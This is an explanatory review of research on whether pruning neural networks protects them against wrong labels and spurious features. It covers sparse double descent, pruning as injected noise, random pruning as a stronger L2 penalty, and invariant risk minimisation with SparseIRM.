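| Network | VGG-16, clean labels | VGG-16, 30% wrong | ResNet-20, clean labels | ResNet-20, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
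| Dense, standard training | 6.6 | 31.5 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
| Dense, longer training | 6.0 | 28.2 | 7.6 | 18.4 |
| Narrower dense network | 6.7 | 17.4 | 8.4 | 16.0 |
| Smallest weights pruned | 5.9 | 15.5 | 7.7 | 16.0 |
| Random weights pruned | 6.4 | 17.8 | 8.1 | 14.5 |
| Smallest weights pruned, the rest rewound | 6.2 | 14.8 | 8.1 | 15.4 |

#### The same training without removing weights

In the first control, the dense network kept all its weights but trained for as many steps as the pruned one, with the same repeated resets of the learning rate. On clean labels, it matched or beat the network pruned by learning-rate rewinding on all five datasets and networks. VGG-16's results were indistinguishable with and without pruning as long as the pruned version kept more than 1 per cent of its weights. Longer training alone can therefore produce the gain on clean labels, which undermines the 2015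 explanation, at least for networks like these.

When labels were wrong, the pruned network did better than the longer-trained dense network on 9 of the 13 benchmarks. The largest difference was for VGG-16 at 60 per cent noise, where the error was 59.5 per cent without pruning and 25.3 per cent with it. Longer training cannot explain this gain, because a dense network keeps fitting the wrong labels as it trains for longer.

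#### Fewer weights from the start

For the second control, Jin and colleagues trained a series of dense networks for the standard time, each 80 per cent as wide as the one before. On clean labels, the best of these did worse than the pruned network in four of the five cases. Making a network smaller is therefore not enough to produce the gain on clean labels.

With wrong labels, the narrower networks got most of the benefit of pruning, and their test error was never more than 2.1 points above the pruned network's. On MNIST with 15 per cent noise, the narrower network did about 4 points better than the pruned one. The paper's text reports a small advantage for pruning on ImageNet with noise, but its table shows the narrower network ahead by 1.4 points. Either way, starting with a small network also protects against wrong labels, so pruning a large one is not required.

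The pruned networks had still trained for longer than the narrower ones, so Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal training. They removed all the unwanted weights in one step, retrained, and gave the narrower networks the same number of training steps. Pruning and narrowing had similar effects on test error and often affected the same examples. For VGG-16 at 15 per cent noise, about 73 per cent of the tenth of examples most affected by pruning were also in the tenth most affected by narrowing. In the other cases the overlap ranged from about 20 to 85 per cent, whereas chance would give 10 per cent.

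#### Which weights to remove

Deleting weights at random beat deleting the smallest ones on 9 of the 13 noisy benchmarks, even though random deletion cannot target the weights that store noise. The table shows that VGG-16 was an exception, but even there random pruning almost halved the dense model's error at 30 per cent noise. These results suggest that the second premise of the case for sparsity, that a limit on the number of weights first removes those that fit noise, does not explain the protection.

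A more likely explanation is that a small network has to use its few weights where they reduce the training error most. Learning a feature that helps recognise trucks lowers the error on thousands of pictures, while memorising one wrong label lowers it on only one. If so, the number of weights left after pruning matters more than which ones they are, because retraining can adapt them to the patterns that many pictures share.

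When labels were wrong, rewinding both the surviving weights and the learning rate gave a test error equal to, or up to 5.5 points lower than, rewinding the learning rate alone. Networks usually learn common patterns before they memorise exceptions, so rewinding the weights probably erases some of the labels memorised in them.

These results depend on the kind of noise. Jin and colleagues' wrong labels were random, so no short rule could predict them. If annotators regularly labelled wolves as dogs, the mistake would form a pattern across many pictures, and a small network could learn it as easily as a correct rule. The controls also did not include early stopping, so the results show that pruning protected these networks against random wrong labels, but not that pruning is the best protection.

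### Pruning as a form of injected noise

Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues argue in *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* that pruning helps because it disturbs the network during training, a rival to explanations based on the number of weights. Deleting weights suddenly changes the signals inside the network, and further training has to make the remaining weights work without the missing ones. Dropout, a standard way to reduce overfitting, has a similar effect because it switches off random units at each training step.

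Bartoldson and colleagues measure the disturbance by the share of test accuracy that the network loses immediately after a deletion:

instability = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before.

If accuracy drops from 85 to 84 per cent, the instability is 1/85, or about 1.2 per cent. Stability is 1 minus this number.

One study trained two image networks, VGG11 and ResNet18, on CIFAR-10 and deleted whole filters (sets of weights that each compute one feature) from the last four convolutional layers. Every pruned version of a network lost the same total number of weights, but the versions differed in whether the smallest, largest or random filters were deleted, and in how many were deleted at a time. The less stable the pruning, the higher the final accuracy tended to be, with a correlation between stability and accuracy of −0.73 for VGG11 and −0.43 for ResNet18. Deleting the largest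 filters gave better results than deleting the smallest, although the usual rule is to delete the smallest.

The pruned networks all ended with the same number of weights, so that number cannot explain the differences between them. In an earlier version of the paper, Bartoldson, Morcos and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern when they deleted individual weights from a smaller network. Deleting larger weights led to a smaller gap between training and test accuracy.

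#### Deleting weights temporarily

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which Bartoldson and colleagues set filters to zero for 50 training steps, about an eighth of a pass through the data, and then let them train again. The final network had all its weights but was about as accurate as one that had lost the same filters permanently. Zeroing the filters for a single step was not enough. Adding random noise to the weights for 1,105 steps also improved accuracy substantially, although in the paper's 2019 version it did not help as much as pruning.

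The benefit disappeared once pruning became too disruptive. When the share of ResNet18's weights removed rose from 46 to 59 per cent, deleting the largest filters no longer did better than deleting the smallest. The gains were also small, with the best pruned VGG11 networks about one percentage point more accurate than the unpruned one. The correlation still held when Bartoldson and colleagues added weight decay and altered copies of the images, both common in practice.

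#### Whether this explains the protection against wrong labels

Bartoldson and colleagues added no wrong labels. In their main experiments, networks still reached 100 per cent training accuracy after pruning, so the gain did not come from leaving labels unfitted. Their explanation is therefore a good match for Jin and colleagues' results on clean labels, where a network could also improve without losing weights.

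The idea that pruning helps by disturbing the network fits the results on wrong labels less well. The narrower networks in Jin and colleagues' second control lost no weights during training, so pruning could not have disturbed them, but they still had most of the protection. Disturbance may add something, since random pruning often did better than removing the smallest weights and would usually disrupt a network more. A direct test would be to train on wrong labels while removing some weights only temporarily. If the network still memorised the labels once the weights returned, the protection would have to come from the smaller size.

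Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that disturbance helps by leading training to a flat minimum, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the error. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE*, combine flatness with sparsity directly. Their method looks for weights x that solve

minimise max f(x + ε) over ‖ε‖₂ ≤ ρ, subject to at most d non-zero weights,

where f is the training error. It thus minimises the worst error within a distance ρ of the chosen weights. During training, the method repeatedly finds the nearest set of weights with only d non-zero values and pulls the network towards it, so that the final deletion causes little sudden damage.

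Lee and colleagues' tests with wrong labels partly replicate the earlier result. With ordinary sparse training, accuracy tended to rise as they removed more weights. Adding the search for flat minima raised it by another 10 to 30 percentage points, and they conclude that sparsity alone is a poor remedy for label noise. They also cite earlier work in which this search made networks more robust to wrong labels without pruning, so much of that gain may not depend on sparsity.

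## How test error changes as more weights are removed

Jin and colleagues chose the sparsity that did best on held-out images for each benchmark, so their gains are measured at the most favourable level. When He and colleagues tested the whole range of sparsity in networks trained on noisy labels, test accuracy first fell, then rose, and finally fell again as they removed more weights. They call this sparse double descent because test error peaks much as it does in ordinary double descent.

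### Four phases of pruning

The main experiments used LeNet-300-100, a small fully connected network, on MNIST, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. He and colleagues gave 20, 40 or 80 per cent of the training images random labels and trained the dense network to the end. They then removed the smallest 20 per cent of the remaining weights, comparing sizes across the whole network, returned the surviving weights to their values from the start of training or soon after, and trained again. Repeating this many times took the networks through four phases:

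1. In the light phase, the network has so many spare weights that training and test accuracy hardly change.
2. In the critical phase, the network can only just fit all the training labels. Test accuracy drops while training accuracy is still high.
3. In the sweet phase, usually above 90 per cent sparsity, the network can no longer fit the wrong labels, and test accuracy climbs to a peak.
4. In the collapsed phase, too few weights remain to learn the real pattern, and training and test accuracy both fall sharply.

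He and colleagues present these results as curves. Quétu and Tartaglione (2023) repeated the experiment with several networks and reported the accuracies in *DSD²*. The table shows their results for a convolutional network with 4.9 million weights. The middle column gives the accuracy under the common rule of stopping pruning once accuracy deteriorates. The last column gives the best accuracy reached while pruning until almost no weights were left.

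| Dataset and share of labels wrong | Accuracy (and sparsity) when pruning stops early | Best accuracy (and sparsity) when pruning continues |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 60.2% (36.0%) | 74.5% (99.6%) |
| CIFAR-10, 50% | 38.6% (48.8%) | 64.4% (99.8%) |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 30.3% (96.5%) | 52.1% (99.6%) |
| CIFAR-100, 50% | 14.7% (95.6%) | 30.2% (99.8%) |

The phases begin at different sparsities in different experiments. When Lee and colleagues trained sparse networks with 25 per cent of the labels wrong, accuracy fell until sparsity reached 80 per cent, jumped to 79 per cent at 90 per cent sparsity, and fell to 77 per cent at 95 per cent sparsity. With more wrong labels, the critical phase comes at a lower sparsity and the sweet phase generally at a higher one.

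The best network is not always in the sweet phase. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Quétu and Tartaglione found the highest accuracy at 86.6 per cent sparsity, still in the light phase, when 10 or 12.5 per cent of the labels were wrong. When 15 per cent or more were wrong, the best sparsity was 99.8 per cent or higher. Going from 86.6 to 99.8 per cent sparsity cuts the remaining weights from about 1.5 million to about 21,000, or from 30 per training image to less than half a weight per image. On CIFAR-100, the best network was in the sweet phase only when half the labels were wrong.

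#### Changing the pruning rule

To test whether the dip arises because pruning by weight size picks the wrong weights, He and colleagues tried two other rules. One removes the weights for which the weight times the slope of the error is smallest, a rough estimate of how much removing each weight would change the error. The other removes weights at random. The dip appeared under all three rules, so it does not depend on a particular way of choosing weights.

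Accuracy also fell before it rose when they fine-tuned the surviving weights, reset only the learning rate, or restarted from new random values. The label errors did not have to be random either. In some experiments, they mixed up only similar classes, such as cats with dogs or trucks with cars, and saw the same pattern.

However, the retraining method does move the dip. In He and colleagues' experiments, networks restarted from new random weights reached the critical and sweet phases at lower sparsities than networks reset to their early weights. At some sparsities, the restarted network was much more accurate because it had already left the dip. Comparing two pruning methods at a single sparsity can therefore be misleading.

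### Why moderate pruning can do harm

The example of benign overfitting showed that removing surplus inputs from a linear model can increase the harm done by noise. A simpler case shows how test error changes over the full range of removals. Suppose a model has 1,000 independent, normally distributed inputs with variance 1, and 100 training examples whose labels are pure noise with variance 1. We delete inputs at random and refit the model each time. When many sets of weights fit the training data exactly, we choose the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

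The best prediction is always zero, so any weight at all is overfitting. With k inputs left, the expected squared error on a new example, measured against zero, is

100/(k − 101) for k above 101, and k/(99 − k) for k below 99.

| Inputs kept | Sparsity | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 500 | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| 200 | 80% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 110 | 89% | 0 | 11 |
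| 90 | 91% | 0.10 | 10 |
| 50 | 95% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 99% | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The model still fits every label as long as it keeps at least 100 inputs, but it has to spread the noise over fewer weights as inputs are removed. It starts to leave some noise unfitted only when it has fewer than 100 inputs. Test error doesn't return to the dense model's level until 99 per cent sparsity.

This example has no collapsed phase because there is no pattern to lose. Its peak is also far higher than in the image networks, which are not linear and usually have some L2 penalty. But the other phases come in the same order, and the example shows why random pruning can do harm even when every weight it removes is useless.

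### Restoring the removed weights

Sparse networks in the sweet phase might generalise well because pruning has led them to a flat minimum, as Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. To test this, Zheng He and colleagues trained a sparse ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, with 40 per cent label noise, for 160 passes through the data. They then restored the deleted weights at zero and trained the whole network for another 160 passes, at the small learning rate used at the end of sparse training.

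After the removed weights were restored, the network left the sparse solution and overfitted severely, even though it was trained in small steps. Those steps should have kept it near the sparse solution if that solution had been in a wide, flat basin of the full network's error. The training error fell steadily along a straight line from the sparse weights to the final ones, so the sparse solution was not a minimum of the full network's error. The networks that had been sparsest before the restoration also ended in the sharpest minima, sharper than that of the original dense model.

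This experiment comes close to the missing test of whether the disturbance caused by removing weights is enough to protect against wrong labels. The benefit disappeared when the weights were restored, so the protection depended on their absence. In Bartoldson and colleagues' experiments on clean labels, the benefit remained after the weights returned.

The case against flatness is less complete. A network that has left wrong labels unfitted can nearly always lower its training error when given more weights, so one would expect its weights to move. The test rules out a flat minimum of the full network, but flatness among the surviving weights could still matter. Lee and colleagues improved sparse networks by searching for this kind of flatness.

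### Distance from the starting weights

He and colleagues propose another explanation, based on how far training moves the weights:

D = ‖w_start − w_end‖₂,

where w_start holds the dense network's initial weights, w_end holds the trained ones, and deleted weights count as zero. Earlier work had suggested that a network must move far from its starting point to memorise wrong labels. On this account, moderate pruning forces the remaining weights to move further, while heavy pruning keeps the network near its starting point.

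LeNet-300-100 on MNIST fits this well. With 20 per cent noise, the distance peaked at about the sparsity where test accuracy was lowest, then fell as accuracy recovered. On CIFAR-100, however, the network in the critical phase was less accurate than the dense one, even though its distance was no greater.

He and colleagues suggest a reason. In a ReLU network, doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's changes the distance but not the predictions. Many image networks also rescale the signals between layers, which makes the size of the weights even less informative. Another weakness of the definition is that each deleted weight adds the square of its starting value to D², whatever the network has learned. If pruning deleted every weight, D would be the length of the vector of starting weights. The distance is at best a partial indicator of overfitting. These experiments do not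 show that it causes the dip, because none of them varied it independently of sparsity.

### When the dip disappears

He et al. saw no clear dip without added label noise. They suggest that the dip may be too small in this case to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations, or that pruning studies test too few sparsities to find it. But real annotation errors can be enough to produce it. Quétu and Tartaglione found the dip on CIFAR-100N, a version of CIFAR-100 labeled by paid annotators, without adding label noise.

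For accuracy to dip early in pruning, the network must also be large enough for the data. When Quétu and Tartaglione pruned small convolutional networks, accuracy rose and then fell, with no initial dip. The dip appeared as they made the networks deeper or wider. ResNet-18 also showed no dip on ImageNet. Its accuracy was 68.9 per cent when dense, 69.3 per cent with half its weights and 67.5 per cent with an eighth. With more than a million images to fit, even the dense network has little spare capacity. But large networks that overfit do not always show a dip. Networks trained on Flowers-102, which has only 1,020 training images, overfitted badly and showed none.

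The size of the dip also depends on when accuracy is measured. He and colleagues' main curves use test accuracy at the end of training. When they instead used the best test accuracy from any point in training, the dip almost vanished, and accuracy generally rose as more weights were removed, until early in the sweet phase. Stopping training at the right moment therefore avoids most of the harm from moderate pruning, and heavy pruning still improves accuracy somewhat. The comparison somewhat favors early stopping, because it uses the test images to choose the stopping point.

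#### L2 penalties

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) proved in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* that tuning the L2 penalty removes the peak in certain linear regressions, so test error never gets worse as the model or the dataset grows. In the pure-noise example, a strong enough penalty shrinks every weight towards zero, so the number of weights has little effect on test error.

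Results for deep networks are mixed. In *Can we avoid Double Descent in Deep Neural Networks?* (2023), an L2 penalty of 0.0001 made the dip fade for a small MNIST network that He and colleagues had trained without a penalty. The same penalty did not remove the dip for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

Quétu and Tartaglione tried other remedies on ResNet-18 with half the CIFAR-100 labels wrong. Test accuracy still dipped at moderate sparsity whether they used an L1 penalty, dropout or heavier data augmentation. A tenfold stronger L2 penalty only moved the dip to lower sparsities, and a tenfold stronger L1 penalty made training fail. So a sparsity penalty does not necessarily prevent the harm from moderate pruning.

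Vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate, respond better to L2 penalties. In *Sparse Double Descent in Vision Transformers*, Quétu, Milovanović and Tartaglione (2023) found the dip at the usual penalty of 0.03. A penalty of 1 removed the dip when 10 or 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, and a penalty of 3 removed it when 50 per cent were wrong. But with the stronger penalty, accuracy collapsed after fewer weights had been removed. They attribute this to a strong penalty making the weights more alike in importance, so that fewer can be removed without harm.

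Removing the dip also doesn't guarantee the best network. *The Quest of Finding the Antidote to Sparse Double Descent* (Quétu and Milovanović, 2023) compared three ways of pruning a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 with 10 per cent noise.

| L2 penalty and pruning | Accuracy | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03, stopping when accuracy deteriorates | 68.1% | 95.6% |
| 0.03, continuing to the end | 74.5% | 99.3% |
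| 1, stopping when accuracy deteriorates | 71.5% | 86.6% |

The strong penalty made it safe to stop pruning early, which took less than half the computation of pruning to the end. But the network pruned through the dip was three percentage points more accurate and had far fewer weights.

#### Learning from another network's predictions

Quétu and Tartaglione removed the dip more reliably with knowledge distillation, in which a student network learns partly from a teacher network's predictions. The teacher was ResNet-18 and the student was the network with 4.9 million weights. The student's training objective was 20 per cent matching the dataset's labels and 80 per cent matching the teacher's predictions. If an image of a truck is mislabelled "frog" but the teacher still gives some probability to "truck", the student gets evidence against the wrong label.

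The dip disappeared at every noise level tested on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, even with a dense teacher. On CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noise, the student's accuracy rose from 74.5 to 81.5 per cent with a dense teacher and to 86.9 per cent with a pruned one. At 10 per cent noise, where the best teacher was still in the light phase, a pruned teacher was no better than a dense one.

Much of the gain may come from access to a larger, more accurate network. The experiment shows that the dip is avoidable, but not that a sparse student resists noise by itself.

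### Random removal as a stronger L2 penalty

Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization*, calculated the exact effect of randomly removing weights from a simple three-layer linear network in which only the middle layer is trained. The first layer turns d inputs into p random features, and the last layer combines many hidden units with fixed random weights. Before training, a random mask keeps each middle-layer weight with probability α, the density. They proved that this has the same effect on test error as keeping every weight and replacing the L2 penalty λ with λ/α.

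This happens because each feature reaches the output by many paths, one through each hidden unit. Suppose the feature needs a total coefficient c. The sum of squared weights is smallest when c is spread across all the available paths, and with the last layer scaled as in the theorem, that minimum is c². If only a fraction α of the paths remain, each must contribute more, and the minimum rises to c²/α. Keeping a quarter of the weights therefore quadruples the minimum sum of squares needed for every coefficient.

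Random removal thus does not rule out any solution in this model. It increases the penalty on large coefficients, so it would change nothing if there were no penalty. At a given width, someone who can tune λ gains nothing from removing weights, because a stronger penalty has the same effect.

#### The formula for noise

The theorem applies when the numbers of inputs, features and examples are all very large and there are many examples per input. Let γ = p/d be the width ratio, and write the penalty as λ = λ₀n/d, where n is the number of examples. The noise-to-sample-size ratio is κ = σ²d/n, where σ² is the variance of the label noise. The part of the test error that comes from noise is then

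(κ/2) · (γ + 2λ₀ + 1 − N/R),

with

N = γ² + (3λ₀ − 2)γ + 2λ₀² + 3λ₀ + 1,

R = √(γ² + (2λ₀ − 2)γ + λ₀² + 2λ₀ + 1).

Without a penalty and with γ = 2, N and R both equal 1, so the noise term is κ(3 − 1)/2 = κ. This matches the usual error from estimating d coefficients from n noisy examples.

With a starting penalty of λ₀ = 0.05, removing three-quarters of the weights cuts the error from noise by about a fifth. When all weights are present, N is 1.455 and R is 1.141, so the noise term is (3.1 − 1.275)/2 = 0.91 times κ. At a density of 0.25, λ₀ becomes 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, N is 2.88 and R is 1.497, so the noise term is (3.4 − 1.924)/2 = 0.74 times κ.

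The stronger penalty also shrinks the signal. In the same model, it raises the error without label noise from 0.004 to 0.035, where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. The total error is the sum of this error and the error caused by label noise.

| Noise-to-sample-size ratio κ | Error at density 1 | Error at density 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.004 | 0.035 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.071 |
| 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

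The two densities give the same test error at κ of about 0.18. Below that, removing weights adds more error through lost signal than it removes by reducing noise. Since κ falls as the number of examples grows, more data can make a useful reduction in density harmful.

#### Tests in real networks

Xue and colleagues also removed weights at random from ordinary networks before training. Test loss was lowest with all the weights in place on MNIST with clean labels and on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noise. It was lowest at an intermediate density on MNIST with 50 per cent noise and on CIFAR-10 with 40 per cent. An intermediate density was also best for photographs of cars with labels from web searches, both when about 29 per cent of the labels were wrong and when about 70 per cent were.

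Reducing the density gave a lower test loss than any strength of L2 penalty on the dense network, so the equivalence between the two did not hold exactly. In the theorem, each feature loses the same share of a huge number of paths, and the features never change. A real network has fewer paths and learns its features, so a mask can change what it can compute. Random removal also improved results when combined with ELR and DivideMix, two training methods designed to handle wrong labels, so it helped even when a network had other protection.

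Xue and colleagues found the lowest losses in wide networks with very few of their weights present, so width and density were not interchangeable. A wide, sparse network has more features than a narrow, dense one with the same number of weights.

### Random pruning when the inputs are noisy

The theorem about L2 penalties applies to fixed features. In *Random Pruning Over-parameterized Neural Networks Can Improve Generalization*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2025) analysed a network that is randomly pruned and then learns its features by gradient descent. The inputs are noisy, but all the labels are correct.

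Each example has two patches. One contains the signal, a single non-zero number whose position gives the class. The other contains random noise in all d positions. The network has m hidden neurons for each of K classes, and a random mask keeps each first-layer weight with probability p.

A neuron that keeps its weight at the signal's position receives the full signal, however many other weights it loses. Noise reaches it through all its remaining weights, so keeping a fraction p of the weights multiplies the typical size of the noise by √p. With 1,000 neurons per class and p = 0.1, about 100 neurons still receive the full signal, and the noise in each falls to about 32 per cent of its original size.

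The other 900 neurons now receive only noise, but they do little harm. The activation function cubes positive values, so the neurons that start out best aligned with the signal grow much faster than the rest and soon dominate the output.

Yang and colleagues prove that if p is at least of the order of log d/m, the network reaches a training loss below a small target ε, and its test loss is at most of the order of

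Kε + exp(−n²/p).

The second term shrinks as p falls, so the guarantee improves with more pruning. But the guarantee is only an upper bound on the loss, and lowering it does not prove that the loss falls.

If pruning is so extreme that p is only of the order of 1/(Km log d), the network will probably have no weights left at any class's signal position. It can still drive the training loss towards zero by memorising the noise in each example, because the noise covers so many positions. However, its test loss will be no better than that of random guessing.

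The result depends on the signal being sparse, the same condition that favoured the LASSO in the 1,000-coefficient example. If the signal were spread evenly over all the positions, pruning would weaken signal and noise by the same factor.

Simulations with 100 training examples partly agreed with the theory. At moderate noise, removing 30 per cent of the weights lowered test error noticeably. Beyond 50 per cent, test error rose steeply while training accuracy stayed perfect. When the noise was doubled, the dense network did badly and mild pruning helped. The benefit was less clear on ordinary images. Random pruning before training kept accuracy about level up to 79 per cent sparsity for a fully connected network on MNIST, and up to 36 per cent for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10.

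### Why some studies find a benefit and others find harm

In the pure-noise regression, keeping five of the 1,000 inputs halves the dense model's error, but pruning to 80 per cent sparsity increases it ninefold. Whether pruning appears to help therefore depends on which sparsity is reported. Jin and colleagues reported the best sparsity and He and colleagues drew attention to the worst part of the curve, so their results are compatible. In Jin and colleagues' own experiments, a ResNet-20 fitted wrong labels slightly better after mild pruning.

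Choosing the best of many sparsities also makes a harmful result unlikely, because one can always choose a lightly pruned network that behaves like the dense one. This approach is reasonable for someone who can check every candidate on correctly labelled images. Someone who prunes to a fixed size, for example to fit a network on a phone, doesn't compare sparsities and may stop in the dip.

The part of the curve that appears in a study depends on the size of the original network. A network with few spare weights may already be past the dip, so pruning it produces only the rise and the final fall. Starting with a narrower network has a similar effect to pruning, which may be why Jin and colleagues' narrow networks were so robust to wrong labels without any pruning.

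The two theoretical analyses show no dip, for different reasons. Xue and colleagues study a limit in which the examples vastly outnumber the features, so the model never passes through the point where it can only just fit every label. Yang and colleagues study noise in the inputs, and their proofs cover mild and extreme pruning but not the range in between. Neither result rules out a dip in an overparameterised network with wrong labels.

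The link between density and L2 penalties does not rule out a dip in test error as weights are removed, because an L2 penalty can also produce a dip in deep networks. *Regularization-wise double descent* (2022) found that the test error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 per cent noise peaked at an intermediate strength of L2 penalty, much as test error peaks at an intermediate sparsity.

Training accuracy gives a rough idea of where a network is on the curve. If a pruned network still fits nearly all of its noisy labels, pruning has not yet removed the noise, and a fall in test accuracy may be only the start of the dip. Quétu and Tartaglione propose a more direct signal, the entropy of the neurons' on-off states. It is highest for a neuron active on half the training images and zero for one always on or always off. In their experiments, the average entropy stayed level through the light and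 critical phases and began to fall as the network entered the sweet phase. They therefore advise ignoring drops in accuracy until the entropy has fallen, for example to 80 per cent of its initial value, and stopping only if accuracy deteriorates after that.

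## A global sparsity constraint against spurious features

Learning random label errors lowers a small network's training error only slightly, but using a spurious feature can lower it a great deal. A limit on the number of weights does not favour leaving such a feature out. The best-known attempt to use sparsity against spurious features therefore combines the limit with invariant risk minimisation.

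### Invariant risk minimisation

Suppose 80 per cent of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90 per cent of those in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but the link between cows and their shape does not. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues based *Invariant Risk Minimization* (IRM) on this difference. They call each dataset an environment and object to the usual practice of shuffling the data together, because shuffling destroys the information about what varies.

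IRM treats a model as a feature extractor Φ followed by a classifier w. The features are invariant if a single w is the best possible classifier in every training environment. Checking this exactly would mean solving a separate training problem for each environment, so the practical version, IRMv1, fixes w at 1 and minimises

Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ‖∇Rₑ(w·Φ)‖²],

where Rₑ is the error in environment e and the gradient is taken with respect to w at w = 1. The gradient is zero when no rescaling of the outputs would lower the error in that environment.

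The standard test is Colored MNIST. Arjovsky and colleagues labelled each handwritten digit by whether it was 5 or above, then flipped a quarter of the labels. They coloured the images red or green so that colour matched the final label 80 per cent of the time in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment. A model that uses only shape can be right 75 per cent of the time in every environment, while one that uses only colour is right 85 per cent of the time in training and 10 per cent in the test.

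In a simplified version, the label y, the class s suggested by the shape, and the colour z are each +1 or −1, and error is measured as squared error. The best rule based on shape is 0.5s, with an error of 0.75 in each environment. The colour rule 0.7z has errors of 0.65 and 0.37, so ordinary training favours colour. But the best multiple of z is 0.6 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the gradient for 0.7z is 0.14 in the first and −0.14 in the second. For 0.5s, the gradient is zero in both. With λ = 100, total error plus penalty is 1.02 + 3.92 = 4.94 for the colour rule and 1.5 for the shape rule.

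Mixing the two features does not escape the penalty. For a rule as + cz, a gradient of zero requires

0.5a + cm = a² + c² + acm,

where m is 0.6 in one environment and 0.8 in the other. Subtracting one equation from the other gives c = ac. If a were 1, the equation would reduce to 0.5 = 1 + c², which is impossible, so c must be zero. The only useful rule without a penalty ignores colour.

In Arjovsky and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training reached 87.4 per cent accuracy in the training environments and 17.1 per cent in the test environment. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) reached 70.8 per cent in the training environments and 66.9 per cent in the test environment.

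The method needs environments that differ. If colour matched the label 80 per cent of the time in both, the rule 0.6z would carry no penalty. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), which applies IRM to text, states the same assumption explicitly. According to *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025), spurious features can also nearly meet IRMv1's condition when the environments are very similar and those features give a low training error.

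### Why IRM fails when features outnumber examples

The simplified example has two features and unlimited data, whereas Zhou, Lin and colleagues studied a linear model with many features and few examples. In their model, the label is a weighted sum of the invariant features plus noise. Each spurious feature is the label plus noise whose strength depends on the environment, and each irrelevant feature is pure noise.

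They prove that IRM cannot single out the invariant features once the total number of features exceeds the total number of training examples. The proof is short:

1. With more features than examples, and linearly independent examples, some set of coefficients fits every label exactly.
2. The training error is then zero in every environment. No classifier can do better than that, so the same coefficients are optimal in all of them.
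3. Every residual is zero, so every gradient is zero and the penalty vanishes.
4. The whole objective is zero. It can never be negative, so using the invariant features alone cannot give a lower value.

A dataset might have 200 examples, 100 from each of two environments, with 5 invariant features and 300 others. The 300 others can fit all 200 labels exactly, with or without the invariant features, and the score is zero either way. The five invariant features alone cannot fit 200 noisy labels, and with a noise variance of 1 they leave an average squared error of about 0.975. The objective therefore ranks a model that uses only spurious and irrelevant features above the right one. More varied environments do not help, because the proof does not depend on the differences between them.

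One might hope for a better objective that picks out an invariant model among the exact fits. Wald, Yona and colleagues (2022), in *Malign Overfitting*, prove that in some settings no method can. Their inputs follow

x = y(μ_c + θμ_s) + noise,

where μ_c is the direction of the reliable signal, μ_s is the direction of the spurious one, and θ depends on the environment. At test time θ can be anything from −1 to 1. A linear classifier w receives a total signal proportional to w·μ_c + θ(w·μ_s). If w·μ_s is at least as large as w·μ_c, the signal vanishes or reverses at θ = −1, and the error there is at least 50 per cent.

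For suitable signal strengths and enough input dimensions, with 99 per cent probability, every classifier learned from the data that fits all the labels with a given margin, however small, has an error of at least 50 per cent in the worst environment. In the same setting, a two-stage method that does not fit every label can make the worst-case error as low as desired. An invariant classifier that fits all the labels exists, but the data do not contain enough information to find it. In so many dimensions, a learner can find the reliable direction only through the training examples, so its useful weights are a combination of those examples. Fitting every label forces it to put weight on examples from the first environment, which adds their spurious signal to the classifier.

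The theorem assumes that the spurious signal is stronger than the invariant one and that both directions are random, which spreads each signal over all the inputs. It therefore doesn't cover problems where a few inputs carry the whole invariant signal, the kind of problem where a sparsity constraint might help.

### SparseIRM

Zhou, Lin and colleagues proposed to close the loophole by limiting how much of the network IRM can use. Their method, SparseIRM, gives each weight of the feature extractor a mask value mᵢ of 0 or 1 and solves

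minimise L(v, m∘Φ) subject to Σmᵢ ≤ K,

where L is the IRM objective including its penalty, v is the final classifier, which has no mask, and m∘Φ is the feature extractor with the masked weights set to zero. The limit K is global, covering the whole extractor.

Searching over masks directly is hopeless, so SparseIRM uses ProbMask, the method of learned probabilities from Zhou, Zhang and colleagues. Weight i stays with probability sᵢ, and the limit becomes Σsᵢ ≤ K. Training repeats four steps:

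1. Draw a batch of examples from each environment, and draw a random mask from the current probabilities.
2. Compute the IRM objective for the masked network.
3. Adjust both the weights and the probabilities by gradient descent.
4. If the probabilities add up to more than K, subtract the same amount from each and cut off the results at 0 and 1, choosing the amount so that the sum is K.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, so step 1 uses a smooth substitute,

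mᵢ ≈ σ((ln(sᵢ/(1 − sᵢ)) + g₁ − g₀)/τ),

where σ is the S-shaped logistic function, g₁ and g₀ are random draws, and τ is a temperature. As τ falls, the values move towards 0 or 1. Step 4 creates exact zeros much as soft-thresholding does. If three probabilities are 1.1, 0.7 and 0.3 after a gradient step and K is 1, subtracting 0.4 gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0. By the end of training, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues found, nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, so the final draw of the mask hardly matters.

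#### Pruning during training or after it

An earlier method, Modular Risk Minimization (MRM), trains the full dense network first and only then looks for a mask that selects a subnetwork that does not rely on the spurious feature. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, where they found that even a network that relies on a spurious feature contains such a subnetwork. According to the paper's poster, the search behind this finding used data distributed like the test data, which limits its practical use because nobody has such data in advance in a real application.

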